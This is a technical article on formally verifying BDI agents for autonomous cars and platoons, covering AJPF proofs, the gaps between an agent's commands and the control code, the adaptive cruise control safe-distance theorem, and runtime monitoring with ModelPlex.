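The abstraction engine also translates the agent's commands, such as braking or holding its speed, into calls to the control code, which operates the throttle and brakes. AJPF's proof covers the agent's behaviour only up to the command, so any claim about the car's motion needs separate evidence about how the control code and the car carry out that command.

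### From `maintain_speed` to the throttle

Suppose the car has just reached the speed limit and the agent executes `perf(maintain_speed)`. The two programs that Dennis and colleagues published then work as follows:

1. The `perf` action sends the engine a message to adopt a goal called `maintain_speed`.
2. The engine adopts it as a perform goal and finds its only plan for it, which has no conditions.
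3. The plan calls `accelerate(0)` in the control code.
4. The engine drops the goal.

The engine has five such output rules.

| Command from the agent | Condition | Call to the control code |
|---|---|---|
| `brake` | The brake pedal gives a reading B | `brake(B)` |
| `brake` | No reading from the brake pedal | `braking` |
| `accelerate` | The accelerator gives a reading A | `accelerate(A)` |
| `accelerate` | No reading from the accelerator | `accelerating` |
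| `maintain_speed` | None | `accelerate(0)` |

If the driver is using the relevant pedal, the engine passes on the pedal's value. Otherwise, the engine calls `accelerating` or `braking` without specifying an amount, and the published simulation used a random value instead. Random values are good enough for testing whether the agent responds to changing percepts, but the simulated drives can't show how quickly a real car would slow down.

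A perform goal has no success check. If a broken cable prevented the call from reaching the throttle, the BDI engine would still drop the goal, and the agent would carry on as though the action had succeeded.

Some of the team's other programs wait for evidence that an action has worked. The satellite agent sends its engine a flight plan to execute, then suspends the intention until it perceives that the satellite is close to its target position. The lane-changing car sends `change_right` and waits for the percept `changed_lane`. However, the engine adds `changed_lane` whenever the car stops crossing between lanes, without checking which lane it is in. If the control code abandoned the manoeuvre and steered back, the agent would still receive `changed_lane` and record that it had overtaken. The engine should also check that the car is in the lane it was heading for.

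Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which separate programs called nodes exchange messages on named channels called topics. Autonomy and Verification's *ROS-A* is an interface that connects agents to such robots. According to the third annual report of RAIN Hub, a British research programme on robots for the nuclear industry, the agent can publish commands to a topic and subscribe to other topics for sensor data. RAIN Hub lists simulations with several wheeled robots, including the Mars rover Curiosity. The interface makes it easier to replace a simulated vehicle with a real one, but publishing a command, like executing `perf`, does not prove that the vehicle moved. The agent learns the result only if it subscribes to a topic that reports it.

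Other work has put real feedback controllers under the agent. Maryam, a member of a vehicle platooning project at the Universities of Liverpool and Sheffield, describes one such system in a series of posts. Controllers written in MATLAB drive each vehicle, and a Gwendolen agent directs them through an abstraction agent. The team tested the system on three small rovers, and the third joined a platoon formed by the other two.

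### A car that stays above the limit

The choice of `accelerate(0)` matters when the car overshoots the limit. The following example uses invented numbers and comes from reading the two published programs by hand. Dennis and colleagues do not report such a run.

The speed limit is 31 metres per second (m/s), or about 69 mph. The car is travelling at 30.5 m/s on a clear road and accelerating at 2 m/s². The engine gets a speed reading once a second. The current reading is below the limit, so the agent does not yet believe `at_speed_limit`. By the next reading, the car has reached 32.5 m/s. The engine adds `at_speed_limit`, the agent sends `maintain_speed`, and the engine calls `accelerate(0)`.

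No plan then slows the car. The agent has achieved its goal and drops it. The agent brakes only if the gap becomes unsafe or the driver brakes, and neither happens here. The car's next motion depends on how the control code handles a request for zero acceleration.

| Interpretation of `accelerate(0)` | Road | Speed 10 seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the actual acceleration at zero | Any | 32.5 m/s |
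| Remove the drive force | Level | Below 32.5 m/s, because of drag |
| Remove the drive force | 3% descent | Up to 35.4 m/s, before allowing for drag |

On the first interpretation, the car stays 1.5 m/s over the limit indefinitely. The agent still believes `at_speed_limit`, which in the engine means that the car is above the limit, so the agent has no reason to act.

In the second case, the outcome depends on the slope. On a 3% descent, gravity accelerates the car by about 0.29 m/s², which without resistance would add 2.9 m/s over ten seconds. In an ordinary car, air and rolling resistance at this speed may cancel most or all of that. On a 6% descent, gravity adds about 0.59 m/s², and the car would probably keep gaining speed.

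The driver can cause a larger overspeed. If the driver presses the accelerator at the limit, the agent sends `accelerate` and the engine passes on the pedal value. When the driver releases the pedal, the agent loses the belief `driver_accelerates`, but it has no plan for that event and no current goal, so it sends nothing. If the control code keeps acting on the last call it received, the car continues to accelerate. In a real car the control code would presumably respond to the pedal directly, but neither the agent nor the engine requires it to.

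The acceleration property that AJPF proved holds throughout both runs, because the agent believes `safe` every time it sends `accelerate`. In the first run, the agent also never sends `accelerate` while believing it is at the limit. A formula about commands can't detect the fault, because the car is going too fast after the agent has commanded it to hold its speed.

### Four places to repair it

The most direct repair is in the control code. The engine already stores the speed limit, so it could pass a target speed to a feedback controller that works both the throttle and the brakes. If engineers can prove that this controller keeps the speed within 0.5 m/s of its target, a target of 30.5 m/s would keep the car within the limit of 31 m/s. They would need to specify which gradients and loads the proof covers, and how the car behaves while approaching the target. The agent's program would not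 change, so the proof about it would still hold.

Another option is to lower the threshold in the engine. With a reading every second and an acceleration of 2 m/s², the car can gain 2 m/s between readings. If the engine added `at_speed_limit` above 29 m/s instead of 31, the agent would stop accelerating in time. A further delay of 0.2 seconds between reading and response would add 0.4 m/s, so the threshold would have to be 28.6 m/s. This change would not require running AJPF again. But the car might settle 2 m/s or more below the limit, and a lower threshold would not stop a hill from speeding the car up later.

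The programmer could also repair the agent by adding an `overspeed` percept and a plan that brakes when it appears. This would slow the car on the hill, but only after it had exceeded the limit. A gentler command than the existing `brake` would be better, because `brake` leaves the force to the control code, and braking hard for an excess of 1.5 m/s could surprise the driver behind.

The agent would then need another plan to stop braking once `overspeed` disappears, and this plan could introduce a new fault. Suppose the car is both too fast and too close to the vehicle in front. It slows below the limit, and the new plan sends `maintain_speed` while the gap is still unsafe. The acceleration property would not catch this, because `maintain_speed` is not `accelerate`. The plan needs `safe` in its guard, and the programmer should check a matching property:

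□ (A maintain_speed → B safe)

The fifth percept would raise the number of input combinations from 16 to 32, and AJPF would have to check the whole agent again.

Finally, engineers could put a limiter between the engine and the car. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built something similar for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear stores. Ordinary navigation software plans the robot's path and sends velocity commands. A separate Gwendolen agent with a single plan requests a stop when the laser scanner detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. An interceptor node receives messages from both and forwards the velocity commands unless the agent has requested a stop, in which case it replaces them with zero.

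The team modelled the interceptor in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it outputs zero whenever there is a stop request and otherwise forwards commands unchanged. The robot runs a Python version, so the proof applies to it only if the two match. They may differ in when the robot starts again. In the Dafny model, a stop request lasts until a message cancels it, but Benjumea and colleagues say the real node resumes when no new stop signals arrive.

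Their result about the agent is weaker. The robot must stop immediately, but AJPF can't express a deadline, so they verified that an agent that believes it is too close *eventually* believes it has stopped. The agent records `stopped` itself right after sending the request, without any reading from the wheels. The part of the test environment that they print supplies `stopped` at random but never `too_close`. If the full version never supplies `too_close` either, the formula holds whatever the agent does.

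The physical tests are therefore important evidence. The team moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, and it stopped every time it detected one within the threshold. They also point out that stopping is not always safe, for instance next to a hazard. A speed limiter for a car should cap the speed rather than set it to zero, because stopping on a motorway would be dangerous. It should also have its own speed sensor, because a limiter that shares a faulty sensor with the engine will miss any overspeed the engine misses. The robot's navigation software and safety agent shared a laser scanner, which the team accepted for a prototype but intends to change.

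### Actions that take time, fail or need to stop

A lane change takes several seconds, and the agent has to keep perceiving and responding in the meantime. Dennis and Fisher note in *Actions with Durations and Failures in BDI Languages* that BDI languages generally assume an action finishes quickly, and usually make the program wait for it. Gwendolen programmers work around this by treating the action as only the start of a process and suspending the intention until a percept shows that the process is over. According to Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), Gwendolen had no other support for long actions at the time.

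Dennis and Fisher had used the same technique for a simulated spacecraft exploring an asteroid field. The agent started a manoeuvre and suspended that intention, so it could deal with a failing thruster on the way. But if the failure made the manoeuvre impossible, separate plans had to detect this, drop the goal and send the control system an abort command. The language did not link those plans to the action they cancelled, so a programmer could easily forget to write one.

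They proposed to attach three conditions to each action, describing when it has succeeded, when it has finished but failed, and when it is still running but should stop. The interpreter starts the action, suspends the goal and watches the agent's beliefs:

- If the success condition becomes true, the interpreter continues with the rest of the plan.
- If the failure condition becomes true, it discards the plan and reconsiders the goal, which may mean finding a new plan or giving up.
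- If the abort condition becomes true, it runs a matching abort action and then treats the plan as failed.

This builds on the goal life-cycle defined in *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014). In that life-cycle, a goal moves between states such as active, suspended and aborting.

Dennis and Fisher illustrate the idea with a wheeled robot that has to move one unit forward, from (0, 1) to (0, 2). Once the motors are off, the move has succeeded if the robot is at (0, 2) and failed if it is anywhere else. With damaged motors, the robot might follow a curve. At one reading it is at (0.5, 1.5), about 0.71 units from its target, and at the next it is at (0.6, 1.6), about 0.72 units away. Because the distance has increased, the abort condition holds and the agent sends the motors a stop command.

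The abort can also fail. In the example, the agent aborts the move at 5.6 seconds and records a failure if the motors are still running after 6.1 seconds. An action can have such a time limit even if nothing else reveals that it has gone wrong. The agent can also store the time of each success and failure, which would let it detect that an action has started to fail more often. Dennis and Fisher warn that a naive implementation would probably make the agent's beliefs too slow to evaluate.

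Their success condition is too strict for a real robot, which will never stop at exactly (0, 2). Someone would have to choose a tolerance, as they would for a car. The following table applies the scheme to the car's commands, with invented thresholds.

| Command | Success | Failure | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| `accelerate` | Speed reaches the limit | Speed has not risen after 5 seconds | Agent loses `safe` |
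| `brake` | Gap is safe again | Speed has not fallen after 0.5 seconds | None |
| `change_right` | Car is in the target lane | Car has stopped crossing but is in another lane | Agent loses `safe_right` before leaving its lane |
| `maintain_speed` | None, as holding a speed has no natural end | None | Speed is more than 1 m/s over the limit |

The published cruise-control agent detects none of these failures. If the throttle breaks, the agent sends `accelerate`, waits, and sends it again if it has not reached the limit, for as long as the gap stays safe. It can't distinguish a broken throttle from a long climb. A brake failure is worse, because the agent sends `brake` once, when it loses the belief `safe`, and then neither repeats the command nor warns the driver.

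To detect a failed command, the agent would need percepts that show the command's effect, such as whether the car is slowing. These percepts would not always identify the fault. If the speed reading doesn't fall after a `brake` command, the brakes may have failed or the speed sensor may have frozen. The safe response may be the same in both cases, such as sounding an alarm and trying a second braking system, but repairing the fault requires knowing which part failed.

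Later work has implemented parts of this. *Implementing Durative Actions with Failure Detection in Gwendolen* (2021), by Stringer, Cardoso, Dixon and Dennis, extends the language so that the reasoning cycle continues during an action and the agent can detect that the action has failed, and demonstrates this on a simple case study. *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, by Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, adds agents that keep a description of how each action should behave and adapt when it stops behaving that way. For a car with worn brakes, this could mean updating the expected stopping distance. But if the agent changes its own plans, someone has to verify the new ones.

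### What the agent assumes of the control system

Some percepts already depend on assumptions about the control system. The formula that produces `safe`, for example, includes the minimum deceleration the car can reliably achieve. A car at 31 m/s that takes half a second to respond and then slows at 6 m/s² stops in about 96 metres. If worn tyres on a wet road reduce the deceleration to 4 m/s², it needs about 136 metres. An engine that still uses 6 m/s² will report `safe` at distances that are too short, even if its sensors are accurate and the agent brakes as soon as it loses the belief.

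The people who build and test each component must supply the evidence for such assumptions. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, by Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, argues that verification should preferably use a robot's modular design, which here means checking each component against a stated requirement. RAIN Hub's tools for this include a contract language for ROS.

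A path planner may be too complicated to verify, but a much simpler program can check each path it returns for collisions with known obstacles before the vehicle uses it, so a complete proof isn't always necessary. Some check is still needed. In simulation, the navigation software on Benjumea and colleagues' robot came close enough to walls and objects to trigger the safety agent frequently, and the agent still had to step in several times after the team adjusted the planner's settings.

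The table below gives the main assumptions for four functions that agents commonly delegate, along with evidence that could support them.

| Function | What the agent assumes | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | The speed stays within a known tolerance of the target on every gradient and with every load the car may meet | A proof about the controller that states its limits on gradient, load and sensor error, with tests on hills to check the model of the car |
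| Steering | A lane change ends in the intended lane, and finishes while the gap there is still safe | A bound on sideways error and on the time taken, with tests at different speeds and on wet roads |
| Path planning | The path avoids known obstacles, the vehicle can follow it, and it arrives in time to be useful | A separate check of every path before use, and tests on maps where the right answer is known |
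| Emergency braking | The car slows at no less than the assumed rate, within the assumed response time | Braking tests with a full load, worn tyres and a wet road, regular inspection, and a second way to stop the car |

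## Joining the agent's proof to a proof about the controller

The minimum braking rate and maximum response time in the last row of that table are also the key quantities in a mathematical proof about cruise control. In *Adaptive Cruise Control*, Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011) proved that cars never collide if they follow a few rules about braking and accelerating. Although Dennis and colleagues took the agent's rule about accelerating from this safety analysis, the two results do not fully fit together, mainly because the earlier proof also has a rule about when a car must brake.

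### Two cars and three options

The proof is about a hybrid program, a formal model that combines discrete control choices with differential equations of motion. The program models a leader car and a follower car on a straight lane. In each round, both cars choose an acceleration and then drive for at most ε seconds before choosing again. The reaction time ε is therefore the longest a car can go without responding to new information.

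Three other constants describe the cars. A is the greatest acceleration, B is the hardest any car can brake, and b is the braking that every car can manage in an emergency. Loos and colleagues keep B and b separate because real cars don't all brake equally well. The dangerous case is a leader braking at B in front of a follower that can only brake at b.

The leader may choose any acceleration from −B to A. The follower has three options.

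| Option | When it is allowed | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | Always | From −B to −b |
| Choose freely | When the gap meets the safe-distance condition | From −B to A |
| Stand still | When the speed is zero | Zero |

In the notation of hybrid programs, the free choice looks like this:

`?Safe; a := *; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A)`

The question mark marks a test, and `a := *` gives `a` any value. The logic ignores runs that fail a test, so the program describes every drive on which the follower keeps to the rules. A formula `[program] φ` means that φ is true after every run. Because a run can stop at any point in any round, this means φ is true throughout the drive.

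The program doesn't specify which option the follower takes or why. So a proof about the program applies to any decision-maker whose choices are always in the table, including a BDI agent whose goals and plans don't appear in the proof.

### The safe distance

The safe-distance condition comes from comparing the two vehicles' stopping distances in the worst case. In that case, the leader brakes as hard as possible just after the follower has checked the gap, while the follower accelerates for the whole reaction time and then brakes only at b. Let v be the follower's speed and w the leader's.

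1. During the reaction time the follower travels εv + Aε²/2, and its speed rises to v + Aε.
2. From that speed it needs another (v + Aε)²/2b to stop.
3. The leader stops after w²/2B.

The gap has to be larger than the follower's total distance minus the leader's. After multiplying out the square and collecting terms, this gives:

gap > v²/2b − w²/2B + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The first two terms are the gap the cars would need if both braked at once. The rest is the distance the follower travels during its reaction time, plus the extra braking distance it needs because it has sped up by then.

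Suppose both cars are doing 30 m/s (67 mph), with A = 3, b = 5 and B = 8 m/s² and a reaction time of half a second. The follower's braking distance is 90 m and the leader's is 56 m, a difference of 34 m. The reaction time adds almost 25 m, so the follower needs a gap of about 58 m.

In the preprint of their paper, Dennis and colleagues reprint this condition without the term εv. This is almost certainly a slip, because the derivation produces the term and the original paper includes it. A later proof about a car approaching a stop sign, in *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* by Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues (2025), also includes it. The omission matters because εv accounts for most of the distance the car covers before it reacts. Without it, the required gap hardly depends on the reaction time.

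| Reaction time | Required gap | Required gap without εv |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 39 m | 34 m |
| 0.5 s | 58 m | 34 m |
| 1 s | 84 m | 36 m |

A car following at 34 m would not be safe. In the worst case above, it would hit the leader after about 3.7 seconds, at a closing speed of about 15 m/s.

The term may be missing only from the printed formula, since the test simulation that supplied `safe` could have used the full one. AJPF's proof holds either way because it doesn't depend on how `safe` is calculated. Dennis and colleagues explicitly assume that the calculation is correct, and such an assumption can hide errors like the missing term.

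The choice of reaction time also affects how the car drives. In *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers*, Loos, Witmer and colleagues studied cars that send each other updates by radio. The designer has to decide how long a car may wait for an update. A longer wait makes the update more likely to arrive but lowers the acceleration that is safe in the meantime.

### Why the cars never collide

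Loos and colleagues define a follower as safely behind its leader if it is further back on the road and, with the follower braking at b and the leader at B, it would stop before the leader's stopping point. Their theorem for two cars is:

safely behind → [program] safely behind

If the follower starts safely behind the car ahead, it stays safely behind however many rounds the cars drive. The proof uses the theorem prover KeYmaera, and the proof file is available on Symbolaris' *Adaptive Cruise Control* page.

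The idea of the proof is to compare the two cars' stopping points, the places where they would come to rest if the follower braked at b from now on and the leader at B. The leader can't brake harder than B, so its stopping point never moves backwards. If the follower brakes at b or harder, or stands still, its own stopping point doesn't move forwards. If it chooses its acceleration freely, its stopping point may move forwards, but the safe-distance condition has left enough room for that until the next choice. So the follower's stopping point stays behind the leader's.

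The proof must also rule out the cars touching while both are moving. If they did touch, the follower's remaining braking distance would have to be shorter than the leader's. Since b is no greater than B, the follower would have to be the slower car. But a slower follower can't close the gap, so the cars never touch.

Loos and colleagues then extended the result to a lane with any number of cars, and to a highway with any number of lanes. The extension is needed because manoeuvres that are safe separately can conflict. Suppose two cars change into the same lane at once, one ahead of a third car and one behind it. The third car would have to slow down for the car ahead and speed up for the car behind. In the verified model, a car may enter a lane only if it will be safely behind the car in front and safely ahead of the car behind. During a lane change, the model counts the car as being in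 both lanes.

The lane-changing agent depends on the percept `safe_right` for all of this. To use the highway theorem, an engineer would have to make sure that `safe_right` covers the gap behind as well as the gap in front.

The theorem assumes that the lane is straight, that the cars have no length (one can account for length by adding it to the follower's position), and that a chosen acceleration takes effect instantly. It also assumes that every car gets accurate information within the reaction time. Loos and colleagues list sensor errors, curved lanes and unsynchronised sensors as future work.

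### The joined argument

To conclude that the cruise-control car doesn't hit the car in front, one would like to argue as follows.

| Link | Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent property | The agent sends `accelerate` only when it believes `safe` | The programmers, with AJPF |
| Belief correctness | When the agent believes `safe`, the gap meets the safe-distance condition | The engineers who build the sensors and the distance calculation |
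| Command execution | The control code turns each command into an acceleration that the hybrid program allows, in time | The engineers who build and test the controls and brakes |
| Control theorem | A follower that starts safely behind and makes only allowed choices never collides | Loos and colleagues, with KeYmaera |

Each claim could be true and the car could still crash, because the first three don't add up to what the fourth requires.

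#### The missing rule about braking

In the hybrid program, a moving follower must brake at b or harder when the gap is too small, whereas the acceleration property doesn't require any braking. Dennis and colleagues write that their agent "adheres to the constraints on the discrete control" in the earlier proof, but the property they checked expresses only one of those constraints.

The published agent does have a plan that brakes when it loses the belief `safe`, so most of the required behaviour is there. A property that captured it would look something like this:

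□ (¬B safe → A brake)

By hand analysis, the published agent violates in two ways the requirement that its latest command be `brake` whenever it doesn't believe the gap is safe. First, it takes a turn or more to send `brake`, which is harmless if the delay is short. Second, and more seriously, an agent that starts without the belief `safe` never brakes for the gap. The simplest fix is to keep the cruise control off until `safe` has arrived once, which would also satisfy the theorem's condition that the follower starts safely behind.

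A proof of this property still wouldn't be enough, because `brake` doesn't always mean braking at b. The abstraction engine passes on the driver's pedal value if there is one. Suppose the two cars are at 30 m/s and 58 m apart, the driver of the rear car presses just hard enough to slow it at 2 m/s², and the leader then brakes at 8 m/s². If the driver never presses harder, the rear car hits the stationary leader at about 21 m/s. If it had braked at 5 m/s² from the start, it would have stopped with more than 24 m to spare.

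The driver can even weaken braking that the agent has already started. If the driver touches the pedal after the agent has sent `brake`, the agent sends it again, and this time the engine requests the driver's lighter value. In a production car the control code would probably apply the harder braking of the two, but nothing in the published programs requires it. Adding a rule that the engine never requests less than b while `safe` is absent could fix this without changing the agent's program.

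The braking rule also makes the drive uncomfortable. Behind a slower car, the published agent would accelerate whenever the gap was safe and brake whenever it wasn't, so the passengers would repeatedly feel braking of 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity. A better design would start to slow gently at a larger gap. The theorem permits that, because gentle braking is part of the free choice, but the agent would need another percept and another plan.

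*Stop and Go Adaptive Cruise Control* describes a method for adding such detail without losing the proof. It starts from an abstract model of safe solutions and shows that a more specific design refines that model and preserves its safety. The same method could be used for designs tuned for comfort or fuel economy.

#### What `safe` has to mean

The second link depends on accurate sensors and on a distance calculation that uses the full condition, with values of A, b, B and ε that suit the actual cars. The follower's manufacturer can test A, b and ε because they describe its own car, but B describes the car in front, which could be any vehicle. If the leader can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the required gap in the example rises from 58 m to 70 m. The leader could also hit a stationary lorry and stop faster than it could by braking.

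The condition can also fail when another driver cuts in and leaves a gap of 20 m. The agent then loses `safe` and brakes, which is the right response. But the theorem doesn't cover this case, because the highway model doesn't allow a car to enter a lane like that, although human drivers often do.

#### The reaction time

The theorem takes ε as given, but the agent, the sensors and the brakes all use up part of it. The safe-distance condition protects the follower for ε seconds after the gap was last measured as safe. Within that time, the sensor must take its next measurement, the software must detect that the gap is now too small, the agent must perceive this and send `brake`, and the brakes must reach full strength.

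With a limit of 0.5 seconds, an engineer might allow 0.1 seconds for the wait between measurements, 0.1 for the distance calculation, 0.1 for the engine and the agent together, and 0.2 for the brakes. If the agent takes 0.3 seconds because it is busy with other intentions, the total is 0.7 seconds. The car would then need a gap of about 69 m, but the calculation allowed 58 m.

AJPF can't rule this out, because Dennis and colleagues treat the agent's reasoning as instantaneous during verification. An engineer could bound the delay by multiplying the largest number of turns between losing `safe` and sending `brake` by the longest time a turn can take on the car's computer. That time is hard to find for a Gwendolen program, because turns vary in length and an ordinary Java system can pause at any point to free memory.

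#### The control code and the brakes

In the third link, the commands `accelerate` and `maintain_speed` must become accelerations in the allowed range. The engine's call `accelerating` doesn't specify an amount, so the control code must keep the acceleration below A. The hybrid program treats holding a steady speed as a free choice, allowed only while the gap is safe. The agent respects this condition when it sends `maintain_speed`, but the control code keeps holding the speed afterwards. Each new round counts as a new choice, so the car must stop holding its speed as soon as the gap becomes too small.

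The brakes must deliver b on every road where the system is used. A 6% descent reduces any car's braking deceleration by about 0.6 m/s², so a car that manages exactly 5 m/s² on level ground needs 102 m to stop from 30 m/s on the descent, instead of 90 m. The overspeed described earlier does not weaken this argument, because the condition uses the car's actual speed and the collision theorem includes no speed limit.

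Ordinary engineering can close all these gaps, and none of them is a reason to avoid joining the proofs. But AJPF checks only the agent and KeYmaera only the controller. No tool checks that the two proofs fit together, so someone has to write out the joined argument and compare the conditions line by line.

### One proof for the program and the road

Teuber and colleagues have worked on this last problem. Their example is a car that approaches a stop sign under the control of a short Java method. One established logic can verify Java programs, and differential dynamic logic, the logic of KeYmaera X (KeYmaera's successor), can express motion, but neither can handle both. Their framework combines the two logics, so that a single formula can describe a loop in which the Java method runs and then the car moves.

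The theorem is that the car never passes the stop sign, however many times the loop repeats. A stop sign is like a leader with zero speed, and the braking condition is the same as the one derived above, with a single braking rate in place of b and B. The controller must both keep the acceleration within limits and brake fully whenever the distance is too short.

The combined formula also has to include rounding, which a separate proof about motion can ignore. The Java program uses whole numbers, while position and speed in the equations are real numbers. The program therefore gets the distance in centimetres and the speed in centimetres per second, each rounded to the nearest whole number, and the proof has to allow for a distance reading that is up to half a centimetre out.

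Teuber and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove the rules of their framework correct, and KeYmaera X to prove the part about the car's motion. They give a proof sketch for the complete system. They say proofs of this size are no longer practical on paper, and they plan to turn the framework into a tool.

The cruise-control agent needs this kind of argument, but applying it there would take a lot of work. Someone would have to supply a logic for Gwendolen programs or verify the Java interpreter together with the agent it runs. The physical assumptions would also remain. The stop-sign example assumes that the readings are exact apart from rounding and that the car brakes at exactly the rate the program requests.

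### From a verified model to running code

A more common approach is to leave the controller's code unverified and check its choices against the model while it runs. Mitsch and Platzer's tool ModelPlex generates such checks from a proof. For the two-car program, the check would test whether the requested acceleration falls under one of the three options. If it does, the theorem covers that choice, however the code arrived at it; otherwise, the car can brake. VeriPhy, a related tool chain, translates the checks into machine code through verified steps, but its guarantee still depends on the sensors and hardware working correctly.

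This works even for controllers that nobody could verify directly. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) uses ModelPlex to build a safeguard for a neural network that drives a car.

Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, tried the approach on Autoware, an open-source autonomous driving system used on real roads. According to Ishii, earlier applications of ModelPlex to vehicles had used only simple simulators. Autoware's planner produces a series of waypoints, each with a position and a speed, and its controller computes the steering and acceleration needed to follow them.

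Ishii first described the controller as a hybrid program, but the steering equations contain sines and cosines, which KeYmaera X handles badly. The proof therefore uses a simpler model, adapted from one for ground robots, which measures the waypoint's position relative to the car and allows any steering and acceleration within certain limits. Ishii proved two properties of it:

- The car stays within a set distance of an arc leading to the waypoint, and if it reaches the waypoint its speed is within a set range.
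- As long as the car is moving and the waypoint is ahead, some sequence of choices would bring it there at the right speed.

The second property doesn't mean that Autoware will make those choices. Neither property is about collisions, which Ishii leaves for later.

To test whether the real controller stays within the model's limits, Ishii set up 163 drives on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, ran each in two simulators, and checked the recordings. The check divides each drive into stretches that end at a waypoint. In these results, a vehicle reaches a waypoint when it comes within 0.2 m of it at a speed within 0.8 m/s of the target.

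| Result for each stretch | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Did not meet the model's starting conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Kept to the limits and reached the waypoint | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Kept to the limits but missed the waypoint | 0% | 0% |
| Broke a limit but reached the waypoint | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Broke a limit and missed the waypoint | 5.7% | 10.3% |

Ishii stresses the zeros, which mean that a car that kept to the limits always reached its waypoint, with every tolerance tried. This is good evidence that the check is meaningful, although it comes from a finite set of simulated drives and not from the proof. The other rows matter just as much to anyone relying on the theorem, because the proof offers no guarantee for stretches outside the verified model. These made up 16% of the stretches in the simple simulator and 23% in the detailed one. The figures also leave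 out 7 drives in one simulator and 19 in the other that produced no recording because planning or control had failed.

One assumption an agent makes about its control system is that the controller will reach a target speed to within some tolerance. In these tests the controller typically came within 0.8 m/s of its target, so an assumed tolerance of 0.5 m/s would have been wrong for this controller, at least with these settings and on these routes.

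Ishii lists several cases in which industrial teams have also applied model checkers directly to driving software. Nenchev and colleagues used CBMC, a model checker for C programs, to verify safety properties of an adaptive cruise control's code. Fritzsch and colleagues used the model checker NuSMV on an automotive control system. König and colleagues checked an industrial behaviour planner, the component that makes decisions much like the agent's, and replayed the counterexamples in simulation to see whether they were real.

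These projects deal with production-scale software, which is far larger than the cruise-control agent or the stop-sign controller, but they model the road more crudely. Ishii points out that the code-level cruise-control study and the NuSMV study treat the system as a sequence of separate steps, without equations for the motion between them. Both studies can catch an error in the controller's logic or arithmetic, but verifying a claim about the distance between two cars still requires a model of how the cars move.

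## Adding time and probability with other model checkers

AJPF can prove that a car eventually brakes, but not that it brakes within half a second. It also tries every input its environment allows, regardless of likelihood, so a run that depends on an extremely rare sensor fault refutes a property just as a common one does. Researchers have dealt with both limits by building a second model of the agent and checking it with another tool. UPPAAL, a model checker for automata with clocks, checks deadlines, and PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, calculates likelihoods. With either tool, researchers must justify the claim that the second model behaves like the agent.

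### Joining and leaving a platoon

*Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) is the most detailed study of timing. A platoon is a line of vehicles in which a professional drives the first and the others follow automatically at short distances. Each follower has feedback controllers for speed and steering, and a Gwendolen agent that decides when to switch them on and off. The agents also exchange messages with the leader.

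A car that wants to join in front of some vehicle X goes through these steps:

1. The car sends the leader a request with the position it wants.
2. If the platoon is below its maximum length, the leader tells X to open a gap.
3. When X reports that the gap is large enough, the leader sends the car an agreement.
4. The car's driver changes lane by hand.
5. The agent switches on automatic speed control, and the car closes up on the vehicle ahead.
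6. When the car is close enough, the agent switches on automatic steering and informs the leader.
7. The leader tells X to close the gap, and then confirms that the car has joined.

A car joining at the rear needs no gap, so the leader can agree immediately unless another manoeuvre is under way. To leave, a follower gets the leader's permission, opens a gap, returns speed and steering to the driver, and reports back after the lane change.

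The team's preprint, *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016), gives distances for these steps. The gap for a joining car is about 17 metres, the normal gap is about 5 metres, and automatic steering requires the vehicle ahead to be less than 20 metres away. On these figures, a car that moves into a 17-metre gap is already close enough for automatic steering, so the closing-up step seems to matter mainly when a car joins at the rear.

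The leader handles only one request at a time. Suppose instead that one vehicle opened a gap to leave while the vehicle behind it opened another for a joining car. If the first vehicle left before the joining car had moved in, the two gaps would merge into a very long one. If the platoon then closed up, it could hit the joining car.

In the agent program, joining is an achieve goal with six plans, one for each situation that can arise during the process, so the agent doesn't need a separate procedure for setbacks. If the leader withdraws its agreement halfway through, the guards of the later plans fail and the first plan applies again. The agent then returns control to the driver and sends a new request.

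### Checking one vehicle's decisions

Kamali and colleagues used AJPF to check a single follower. The main safety properties have the same form: if the agent never comes to believe something, it never takes a certain action.

| If the agent never believes that... | it never... |
|---|---|
| the leader has agreed to its joining | starts the lane change |
| the leader has agreed to its joining | switches on automatic speed control |
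| it has changed lane | switches on automatic speed control |
| it is close enough to the vehicle ahead | switches on automatic steering |
| the leader has agreed to its leaving | switches off automatic speed control |

They also verified progress properties, for example that the agent eventually starts the lane change if each of its requests eventually leads to an agreement.

The safety formulas are weaker than they look. In simplified notation, the first one is:

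□ (G joining ∧ ¬B agreement) → □ ¬A change_lane

The left side is true only if the agreement never arrives during the run. A faulty agent could change lane at once and receive the agreement ten seconds later. The left side would then be false and the formula true, even though the agent did what the rule forbids. Kamali and colleagues also give a stronger version, in which the agent does not change lane unless it has first received the agreement, and say they print the weaker instances for brevity. The published plans support the stronger version, because the plan that starts the lane change has the agreement in its guard. Anyone using the proof as evidence should still ask for the stronger formula.

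The requirement behind the last row of the table is that the driver should not get control back until the gap is open. The property ensures this only if the leader waits for the gap to open before agreeing to let the vehicle leave. Kamali and colleagues state that the leader does wait, but in their description of the leaving procedure, the leader agrees first and the gap opens afterwards.

With random inputs, even this check was infeasible, so the team wrote two automata that give the agent only the inputs its vehicle and the other agents could plausibly produce. With these, the check took about 20 minutes. The preprint reports about 12 hours, and the conclusion of the later paper still mentions 12 hours for some properties.

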